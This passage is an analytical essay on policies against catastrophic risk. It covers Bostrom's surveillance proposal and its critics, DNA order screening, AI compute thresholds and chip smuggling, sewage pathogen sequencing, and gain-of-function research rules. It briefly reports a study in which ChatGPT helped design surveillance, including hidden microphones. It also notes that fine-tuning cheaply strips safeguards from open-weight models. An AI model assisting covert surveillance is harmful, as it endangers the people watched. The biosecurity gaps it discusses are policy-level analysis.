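Surveillance might increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković names this danger after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance drifts towards totalitarianism, totalitarianism radicalises more people, and governments respond with more surveillance. He recommends working to deradicalise people and limit totalitarian movements, as additions to Bostrom's policies, not as a refutation.

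A novel is weak evidence, but even a small effect would matter. If one in a hundred of the 800,000 people wrongly flagged each year became a would-be destroyer, the system would create 8,000 more of them a year, as many as there were at the start.

American prisons give some idea of life under constant monitoring. In *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time* (2026), former prisoners described a "panopticon" that left them feeling dehumanised, full of self-doubt and mistrustful of the technology and the institution. Prisoners lose much more than their privacy, so the study can't isolate the effect of surveillance, and feeling mistrustful is very different from wanting to kill people. But the prisoners' mistrust does count against Bostrom's hope that effective monitoring would foster a climate of trust.

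### Permanent tyranny

A government that could see everything could also find every opponent before a rebellion began. If it ruled the whole world, there would be no foreign rival to bring it down and no freer country to show that life could be better. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Bostrom himself writes that if a bad enough ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress".

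Bostrom's threshold for devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover, so a surveillance state could prevent devastation and still increase existential risk. For example, if there were a 10 per cent chance of devastation, and a one-in-ten chance that humanity would never recover from it, the existential risk would be 1 per cent. A surveillance state that removed this danger entirely, but had a 2 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, would prevent at least 120 million expected deaths but double the existential risk. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

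Surveillance could itself be dangerous because it gives governments more power over individuals. Governments have caused some of the deadliest disasters on record within their own borders, including the famine that killed tens of millions of people in China around 1960. Rulers who feared losing power might also suppress harmless inventions or develop dangerous weapons for their own use.

Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might make tyranny less likely by forestalling a cruder one begun in a panic. He also suggests designs that require several independent bodies to approve any use of the system and that show each official only the information they need. These safeguards would work only as long as the bodies stayed independent, and a government that controlled the police and the cameras would be well placed to end their independence.

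### Less intrusive alternatives

A technology counts as a Type-1 vulnerability only if it would devastate civilisation by default. Critics often point out that good vaccines or masks could stop an engineered pandemic without mass surveillance, but a pathogen that ordinary defences could stop would not meet this definition. The disagreement is therefore about whether any technology will meet it, which a government would rarely know in advance.

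Ćirković would reduce this uncertainty by mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another. Governments could then steer away from a black ball before anyone drew it. But a malicious person could use the same map to look for one. Nielsen observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several ambitious people to found what became the leading AI companies.

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that civilisation could collapse without anyone intending harm, because its systems have become too complex and too dependent on one another. For example, after the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Manheim thinks that restraint and global governance might reduce this kind of risk, but that preventive policing would not. A worldwide monitoring network could even increase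 the risk if people relied on it and neglected other defences.

### AI surveillance and privacy

Until recently, staffing limited how much mass surveillance any government could carry out. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff for 16 million people. At that ratio, watching the world would take more than 40 million staff. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI has dramatically reduced the cost and labour of surveillance. It adds that democracies use AI this way too. Several American police departments, for example, have worked with private companies to introduce software that predicts crime.

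AI can also help plan surveillance. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) tested whether the chatbot would help design surveillance systems. It complied with 80 per cent of 15 requests about infrastructure, including one for hidden microphones in an apartment. Another answer described how to track drivers' locations, eyelids and emotional states. The test was small and did not examine whether the plans would work, but it suggests that a would-be tyrant may need fewer willing experts than before.

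The same technology might allow monitoring that reveals less. Nielsen proposes research on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He notes that Apple has far more information about him than the Stasi had about most citizens, yet technology companies seem to have done much less harm. One likely reason is that Apple has no police powers, whereas the Panopticon would combine them with that much information. Most existing surveillance has had little outside oversight, which Nielsen finds encouraging because it leaves obvious room for improvement.

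Cryptography can already protect some of the privacy that surveillance threatens. In 2010, the FBI identified a pair of bank robbers by collecting more than 150,000 phone numbers from masts near their robberies and looking for ones that appeared repeatedly. Cryptographers have since shown how to find the matches while keeping the other numbers secret. This works because the police know the exact pattern they are looking for. A system meant to recognise an unfamiliar weapon in someone's kitchen would have to examine everything there. An AI monitor could delete whatever it judged innocent, but citizens would then have to trust whoever controlled the AI and decided what counted as suspicious.

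Monitoring fewer people reduces all of these problems. If a dangerous technique required skills or equipment found only in certain laboratories, a government might need to watch 100,000 people instead of eight billion. With the same error rate, it would wrongly flag about ten people a year, few enough for investigators to examine each case carefully. Most people would never come under surveillance, and a future tyrant would inherit much less power. This approach fails once anyone can carry out the technique at home, without rare skills or equipment.

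## Monitoring DNA orders, computing power and outbreaks

Governments can also monitor the things a dangerous project needs instead of the people who might attempt one. This is easiest when those things are hard to make and sold by only a few suppliers, such as synthetic DNA or advanced computer chips. If someone gets past this monitoring and releases a pathogen, health officials can still look for it in sewage and travellers.

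### Synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can type its sequence into a company's website and receive the DNA by post. A virus is little more than a short genome in a protein shell, so the same service could supply much of what someone needs to rebuild one. Staff at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work against pandemics, report in IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) that they looked at more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and each order shows who the customer is and what they want. AI may make checking these orders more important. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, find that AI so far helps people more with biological work on a computer than in a laboratory, and DNA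 synthesis is the step that turns a digital design into a physical molecule.

A provider that screens its orders first confirms that the customer exists, works somewhere with a reason to order DNA and is not on a sanctions list. Software then compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A stretch of 50 letters has 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences, so if the software checks every stretch of that length, an exact match is almost never a coincidence. But dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives, so a match doesn't prove that the order is dangerous. A biologist therefore reviews the order, may ask the customer what the DNA is for, and decides whether to ship it, refuse it or alert the authorities.

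Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. In 2006, journalists bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted them properly. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this as one of several episodes that prompted the industry to act. The leading firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have most of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes this history as a series of reactive steps.

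Most smaller DNA providers have not adopted screening. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some may screen without advertising it, but Sentinel's staff ordered a short fragment of the Ebola genome to a shared office and were asked no questions.

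DNA providers pay for screening, but the benefit goes to everyone else. Comparing sequences is cheap because several tools are free. Checking customers costs more, though AI can reduce the cost. One study found that a check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI, at similar accuracy. For a typical gene order of $70 to $210, the check with a human reviewer would cost 7 to 20 per cent of the price, and the check with AI less than 2 per cent.

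### How many providers have to screen

It might seem that one careless supplier makes all the others' checks pointless. Sentinel's staff argue that it doesn't, provided that an attacker can't tell which supplier is careless. A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose that a share *c* of providers screen, that their screening catches a share *e* of dangerous orders, and that the attacker picks providers at random. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1 − *ce*. After each failure there is a chance *r* that police catch the attacker or the attacker gives up. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventually getting the DNA is

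(1 − *ce*) / (1 − *ce*(1 − *r*))

If screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders and *r* is one half, the results are as follows.

| Share of providers that screen | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

The first few providers to screen DNA orders achieve very little, and later ones achieve much more. This is the main argument for requiring screening by law. Sentinel's staff set a target of 80 per cent by 2030. Under the formula, if providers refuse orders without reporting them, *r* is zero and a persistent attacker always succeeds eventually.

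The benefit of partial coverage disappears if attackers can identify the providers that don't screen. Sentinel's staff compare screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped police recover stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. Sentinel's staff therefore oppose publishing lists of providers that screen.

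### Screening rules in late 2026

The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) allowed researchers with federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screened orders. Providers were to check stretches of 200 DNA letters starting in April 2025 and stretches of 50 starting in October 2026. But they only had to attest that they complied, and independent tests found that some screened badly. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

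The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main changes. Suppliers must run every order of 50 letters or more through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers with mock dangerous orders. Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in a customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

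The federal policy on screening DNA orders applies only to people who take federal research money, which is its largest gap. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy also conflicts with the advice to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers screen. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, because researchers need to know where they may buy. The list would do less harm if the law required every supplier to screen, since an attacker would then have to assume that all of them did.

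*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports the reactions of three American experts, who all thought screening worthwhile. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that no supplier sees what a customer buys elsewhere, so a buyer could split a dangerous order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that biologists can alter an organism's DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time.

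Congress could extend the duty to all suppliers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January. It would require providers to screen orders, verify customers and undergo audits, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. Providers would also have to help detect split orders without revealing customers' sequences to one another. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027.

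Europe does not yet legally require screening either. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU screen its orders, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue. The screening rules are part of a much larger package, which is expected to be adopted in 2027. Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) reported that ministers were still arguing in June 2026 about the Act's extension of drug monopolies. Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024 and has named mandatory screening as a priority. New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

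About a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in China, which has no national screening policy, though large firms such as BGI say they screen. American rules may affect some of the others. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and a foreign company that wants their business has to comply. At least one German provider has already bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

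Whether screening is worth its cost depends on how many pandemics it would prevent, which nobody can observe. A British analysis estimated a benefit of £3.50 for every £1 spent and a net gain of £150 million a year. Those figures imply a cost of about £60 million a year, and screening would break even if it prevented only two-sevenths as much harm as the analysis assumed. Legitimate customers mainly face delays when software flags a harmless order, and the risk that a screener will leak a valuable sequence. Cryptographic tools reduce that risk by checking orders without revealing them.

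Technical change is making DNA orders harder to screen. Researchers have found gaps in screening for AI-designed sequences, and providers have improved their tools in response. Biologists have also become better at assembling long DNA from short pieces. Up to five times as many manufacturers make short pieces as make long DNA, and it is much harder to tell what a single short piece is for. Sentinel's staff concede in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself and that they might one day give screening a lower priority. This concession carries some weight because they have spent years promoting screening.

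### Why computing power can be counted

Training a large language model takes roughly

6 × *N* × *D*

arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) that it uses for each piece of text, and *D* is the number of pieces of text it learns from. A run of 10²⁶ operations is a common legal threshold for the most advanced models. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice manages perhaps 40 per cent of that. The run would therefore occupy about 32,000 chips for three months. At around $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $1 billion, and with their cooling they would use as much electricity as a small town.

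Few companies can supply the chips used to train advanced AI models. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest features. A government can therefore hope to learn how many chips exist and who bought them, but it can't learn what the buyers do with them. A chip order doesn't show what the customer wants to make, as a DNA order does, because the same chips can train a drug-discovery model or a model that plans cyberattacks.

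Lawmakers use training compute to decide which developers to regulate because developers can calculate it before a model exists. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California adopted the same threshold later that year. Developers calculate the figure themselves. Officials could compare it with records of chip sales or a cloud company's bills, but no government routinely does so.

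### Export controls and smuggling

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, and a year later it extended the restriction to weaker versions that Nvidia had designed to comply. The Commerce Department decides on licences and investigates violations. But in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the earlier rules had allowed, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

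These controls aim mainly to keep a rival country behind, not to prevent a catastrophe. They could help prevent one if the leading developers spent their longer lead on safety. They could also increase the danger by making the race more hostile, which leads teams to take more risk in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. The controls are also expensive for Nvidia, which wrote off $4.5 billion in one quarter after the US government restricted sales of its H20 chip in April 2025.

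Smugglers have evaded the export controls on chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on scattered evidence such as court cases and traders' advertisements. If one developer could gather 140,000 H100s in one place, they could do more than four runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

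Nvidia long played down the smuggling of its AI chips. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Huang testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by the company or Huang. The testimony makes it hard to deny that smuggling occurs, but it does not show how many chips reached China.

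Some members of Congress want chips to have built-in location verification. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within five thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key to a device near the server.

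Location checks reveal only a rough position, so they intrude little on honest customers. Nvidia has worked on optional location software but objects strongly to remote "kill switches", which hackers might exploit. Chinese officials questioned the company in 2025 about possible hidden controls in its chips, and foreign buyers who suspect such controls may turn to other suppliers. Location checks would not cover chips already sold without them, or stop a Chinese company from legally renting computing power in a foreign data centre.

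### Efficient algorithms and open weights

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take 3,200 after 27 months and 320 after another 27, so a fixed threshold would no longer cover it within a few years.

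DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had already shown how this could happen with its V3 model of December 2024, which used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion pieces of text. By the formula above, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, yet the model performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time. DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had weakened to meet the first export rules. Some models also improve by spending longer on each answer, and thresholds don't count that computing because it takes place after training.

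Defenders of thresholds argue that new abilities usually appear first in the largest models. By examining those models, regulators can learn what smaller developers will be able to build a few years later, and prepare for it. They may have little time if a developer releases its model openly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

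Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without the chips needed to train it. A single server with eight H200 chips can run DeepSeek's V3. Özcan and colleagues add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further, and that licence terms hardly restrain them. Controls on chips still limit how many copies someone can run, which matters for a company that wants thousands of AI agents working at once, but they do very little to hinder a person who needs one capable assistant.

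### Finding a new pathogen in sewage and travellers

Most outbreak monitoring looks for known diseases. American officials test sewage from well over 100 million people, but only for particular viruses, so the tests would not detect a new one. Pathogen-agnostic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample.

Laboratory staff collect sewage from a city or an aircraft, extract the DNA and RNA, and sequence hundreds of millions of fragments. Nearly all come from bacteria, plants and harmless viruses. Software discards the fragments it recognises and searches the rest for warning signs. One is a fragment that resembles a known human virus but doesn't quite match it. Another is a piece of a virus joined to DNA that would never occur beside it in nature, which suggests engineering. A third is an unfamiliar sequence that keeps doubling in abundance from week to week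 in several places, as it would in an epidemic. If a biologist confirms the result, the laboratory can make a specific test and look for patients.

The more material a laboratory sequences, the earlier it can detect an outbreak. Suppose that when 1 per cent of a city has caught a virus in the past week, one fragment in ten million comes from it, and that the software raises an alarm after finding ten such fragments. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments a week will raise the alarm when 0.1 per cent of the city has caught the virus that week. If infections double every week, the total so far is twice the latest week's number, so 0.2 per cent of people, or 2,000 in a city of a million, have had the virus by then. If transport, sequencing and confirmation take two weeks, the total grows to 8,000 before anyone can act.

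Sequencing ten times as much would trigger the alarm at 200 infections instead of 2,000, about 3.3 weeks earlier. If a billion reads cost $2,000, this would raise the yearly sequencing bill for one site from about $100,000 to $1 million. Cutting the delay from two weeks to one would save a week and might cost much less. These numbers are illustrative and vary enormously between viruses. If a virus left a hundredth as much material in sewage, the basic system would not detect it until 10 per cent of the city caught it in a single week.

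Sequencing samples from sick people can detect an outbreak much sooner. Siddhanth Sharma and colleagues proposed an American network called Threat Net, which would sequence samples from emergency department patients with respiratory illness. In their model, with 30 per cent of hospitals taking part, the network had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 after 79 infections nationwide. They estimated that it would cost $400 million to $800 million a year. But the network would work only if some people soon became ill enough to go to hospital. A pathogen with a long incubation period, one of the traits the Future of Humanity Institute worried about, could infect a great many people before then. Monitoring sewage is better for detecting such a pathogen, because people can shed a virus before they feel ill.

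Testing air travellers can help detect what is spreading in countries that do little sequencing of their own. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has swabbed volunteers from international flights since 2021. In the first few months, it found two new subvariants of the Omicron strain of COVID-19 one week and six weeks before other American laboratories reported them. The programme was testing for COVID-19, so these results don't show that it would have detected an unknown virus. According to a 2025 model by Guillaume St-Onge and colleagues, testing aircraft sewage at 10 to 20 well-chosen airports could give the whole world useful warning.

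Detecting an outbreak early helps little unless governments act on the warning. In late December 2019, a Chinese company found a new coronavirus by sequencing a patient's sample without looking for any particular pathogen. The genome was public by January 11, when China had reported only 41 cases. Most governments waited until March to take strong measures. Officials will find it even harder to justify closing a border when the warning is based on ten fragments of RNA and there are no patients yet.

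Monitoring sewage intrudes on privacy much less than monitoring people does. Samples contain human DNA, but laboratories can delete the human sequences from their data, and a sample from a treatment plant serving 100,000 people reveals almost nothing about any one of them. Testing sewage from a single dormitory or prison is more intrusive. Coverage is a bigger problem than privacy, since about a fifth of American homes have septic tanks and many of the world's cities have no central sewers.

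### How the three compare

| | Coverage in late 2026 | How someone could escape it | Burden on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA orders | Most large providers and few small ones | A supplier that doesn't screen, or another source of DNA | A small fee, and delays for flagged orders |
| Advanced chips | New sales by a handful of companies | Smuggling, renting abroad, or efficient and downloaded models | Lost sales and licence applications for sellers, little for ordinary users |
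| Outbreaks | Some cities, airports and hospitals | A pathogen that leaves little trace, or a region nobody monitors | Almost none beyond the cost to taxpayers |

False alarms do far less damage in these systems than under Bostrom's Panopticon. A mistaken flag on a DNA order delays a parcel, and a false signal in sewage leads to another test. Officials can therefore make the alarms sensitive, which they could not do if each one sent police to somebody's home.

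Only monitoring DNA orders and computing power can stop a disaster before it begins. Outbreak monitoring works after people are infected, though it also catches natural epidemics and laboratory leaks, which checks on DNA orders would not prevent. No equivalent exists for a dangerous AI model, because a stolen or downloaded copy leaves no physical trace comparable to a pathogen in wastewater.

Cheaper DNA synthesis and more efficient algorithms make it easier to get round controls on DNA orders and computing power, while cheaper sequencing makes outbreaks easier to detect. A government with a limited budget has reason to tighten DNA screening now, while a few companies still dominate the market, and to spend a growing share of its budget on detecting outbreaks as their dominance fades.

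## Restricting dangerous biological research

Screening DNA orders can stop someone with no legitimate reason to build a pathogen, but not a well-equipped laboratory that has permission to build one. To limit the risk from such laboratories, scientists and governments have halted research or restricted how laboratories may do it. Biologists first tried this in 1974, and American laboratories still follow rules that grew out of that attempt.

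### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people, and Berg put the experiment off.

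In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would enable bacteria to make new toxins or give them new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories had no power to enforce the halt, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

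The halt ended in February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to let most experiments resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to keep a few off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into rules in June 1976. Physical containment levels ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory bench, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks. For riskier work, scientists also had to use bacteria so weakened that no more than one in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory.

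An NIH team then tested the original fear by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice in a maximum-containment laboratory. The team reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other specialists had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become an epidemic germ. NIH relaxed its rules in steps, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

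Most laboratories were delayed by two years at most, though some work on tumour viruses waited until 1979. The rules also changed where and how scientists did their research. In 1978 a Harvard team went to a British military laboratory to try to clone the human insulin gene, because the work required P4 containment, but ended up with a rat gene that had contaminated its samples. The company Genentech assembled the human insulin gene chemically, which the rules treated more leniently, and succeeded first.

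Asilomar's reputation as a success depends partly on luck. The danger turned out to be small, so the absence of accidents doesn't show that the precautions were necessary. The scientists did well to set rules they could loosen, and then run experiments to find out whether they should.

Critics complained that the public had no say. Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the halt. The following year the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents with no expertise in the subject to study them. After several months the board recommended allowing the work with a few extra safeguards. This is one case of evidence against the assumption that ordinary citizens would have banned all such research.

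The organisers also left deliberate misuse off the agenda. In testimony to the US Senate, Wolinetz (2024) distinguished biosafety, which protects people from pathogens, from biosecurity, which keeps pathogens away from people who would use them for harm. Asilomar dealt only with biosafety. At about the same time, the Soviet Union secretly began using genetic engineering in its biological weapons programme. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would hardly have stopped that programme, but it might have led to rules on who could do dangerous work and what they could publish. Biologists had to improvise those rules decades later.

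NIH's rules were binding only on institutions it funded, though companies mostly followed them voluntarily. In 1977, Congress considered extending the rules to companies by law, but it never did.

### Gain-of-function research

In late 2011, two teams, one led by Fouchier in Rotterdam, announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most such research is harmless, but the disputed experiments make a pathogen more transmissible, more lethal or harder to treat.

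The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic and which mutations to watch for in birds. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would copy the method. A panel that advises the US government on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out the details. It changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in full in 2012. Meanwhile, flu researchers voluntarily halted such experiments for a year, though they had planned to stop for only 60 days.

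The American government responded in March 2012 with a policy requiring a review of research that made certain listed agents more lethal or transmissible. Officials could classify the research or end its funding if lesser measures were not enough (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) reported new funding conditions for work on H5N1 and 14 other agents, which pleased many people but not some advocates of tougher oversight. A further policy in September 2014 required scientists working with any of the 15 agents to alert their institutions to potential dual-use problems, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*.

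In October 2014, the White House stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The decision followed accidents at federal laboratories that summer, including the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox, and was stricter than earlier measures. It interrupted 21 NIH projects, about half of which officials later exempted. Some of the exempted projects aimed to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that scientists could test treatments. These were gain-of-function experiments by any literal definition, but few people had intended the pause to cover them.

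The pause lasted until December 2017. By then the government had commissioned a risk-benefit study of about a thousand pages, but the study mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones and did not settle how likely a laboratory was to start a pandemic. NIH could not resolve the argument with an experiment, as it had with *E. coli* and mice, because nobody could deliberately expose people to an altered flu virus to see whether it spread.

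In place of the pause, a committee in the health department began to review proposals before they were funded. Klotz and Koblentz judged the new rules' principles reasonable but thought the review process needed strengthening. One weakness was that the funding agency decided which projects to send to the committee, and it sent only a handful. The process therefore depended heavily on officials' private judgement about their own grants. For example, NIH did not send American-funded experiments in Wuhan that altered bat coronaviruses, because its staff had decided the rules did not apply. Those viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, so the experiments are not evidence that the pandemic began in a laboratory.

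In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy that covered more pathogens and experiments than the previous rules but was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). COGR, an association of research institutions, said it would place substantial new burdens on them. Lipsitch, who had criticised the Rotterdam experiments, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

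The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Lipsitch cautiously supported this order too. Other experts thought its wording was so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk research.

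### The July 2026 policy

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was dated July 20 and released on July 28, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers an experiment if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses to farming.

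The outcomes are so broad that useful research can fit each of them.

| Outcome for the pathogen or toxin | Useful research that could fit the words |
|---|---|
| More harmful effects | Restoring a gene to a weakened bacterium to learn what the gene does |
| Weaker protection from immunity or vaccines | Finding out how a virus might escape a new vaccine |
| Resistance to drugs, or harder to detect | Checking how quickly bacteria become resistant to a new antibiotic |
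| More stable, transmissible or easily spread | Breeding a vaccine strain that survives without refrigeration |
| A change in which species or tissues it infects | Adapting a human virus to mice to test treatments |
| More susceptible hosts | Breeding mice that catch a human disease |
| Return of an eradicated or extinct agent | Reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus to study why it was so deadly |

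Whether the new policy covers an experiment depends almost entirely on the research's potential consequences. Earlier policies applied their strictest rules to listed pathogens or those with pandemic potential. The new one applies to any biological agent, including those that attack crops and livestock. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a shift from a limited list to the potential consequences of the research. A list is easy to apply, but it omits organisms nobody thought to include, and can therefore miss new engineered pathogens. A rule based on consequences avoids this gap, but competent biologists can disagree about whether it covers a given experiment.

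Research that only might lead to one of the outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and agencies may fund it after a review. The scientist and a committee at the scientist's institution first assess the risks and write a plan to keep the work from becoming the prohibited kind. A single national board then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or when national security requires it. The board must name its members and publish an annual report, which partly addresses Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 policy.

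NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued that funders would no longer review the research they fund themselves. This change is the policy's best answer to the failures of the 2017 system, but the "independent third-party review body" is less independent than its official title implies. Federal funding agencies set it up, officials sit on it alongside outside experts, and the funding agency still makes the final decision.

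The board may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not covered. If NIH makes about 10,000 new awards a year, each with such a statement, auditing a quarter would mean 2,500 cases a year from NIH alone. The board will probably check far fewer, so the system relies heavily on scientists' honesty and fear of penalties.

As under the DNA screening policy, offenders can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and a scientist's violation can count against the whole institution. Institutions must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the law on fraud against the government, under which courts can award three times the government's losses.

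Scientists who unexpectedly produce a prohibited result must stop work and report it within 24 hours, and they can lose funding for failing to recognise what they have made. Unlike the American rules for pilots, the policy promises no leniency to those who report promptly. A researcher with an ambiguous result may therefore prefer not to examine it closely.

Privately funded research remains the policy's largest gap. A company that takes no federal funding can legally do any of the research the policy describes, though the government encourages it to adopt similar controls and warns that refusing may count against it if it applies for a grant. Universities with federal funding must identify such work and report it annually even when a private donor pays, but the policy only encourages them to stop it. The government acknowledges in a footnote that closing the gap would require further legislation,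 and it has asked a working group to study the options. The recombinant DNA rules had the same weakness, and so does the federal policy on DNA orders.

Work done only on a computer is also exempt unless it involves a foreign country or institution that the government distrusts. A scientist can therefore use federal money to design a dangerous virus with AI, but not to make it. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that a group of officials will monitor AI in biology instead.

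### Support, criticism and delay

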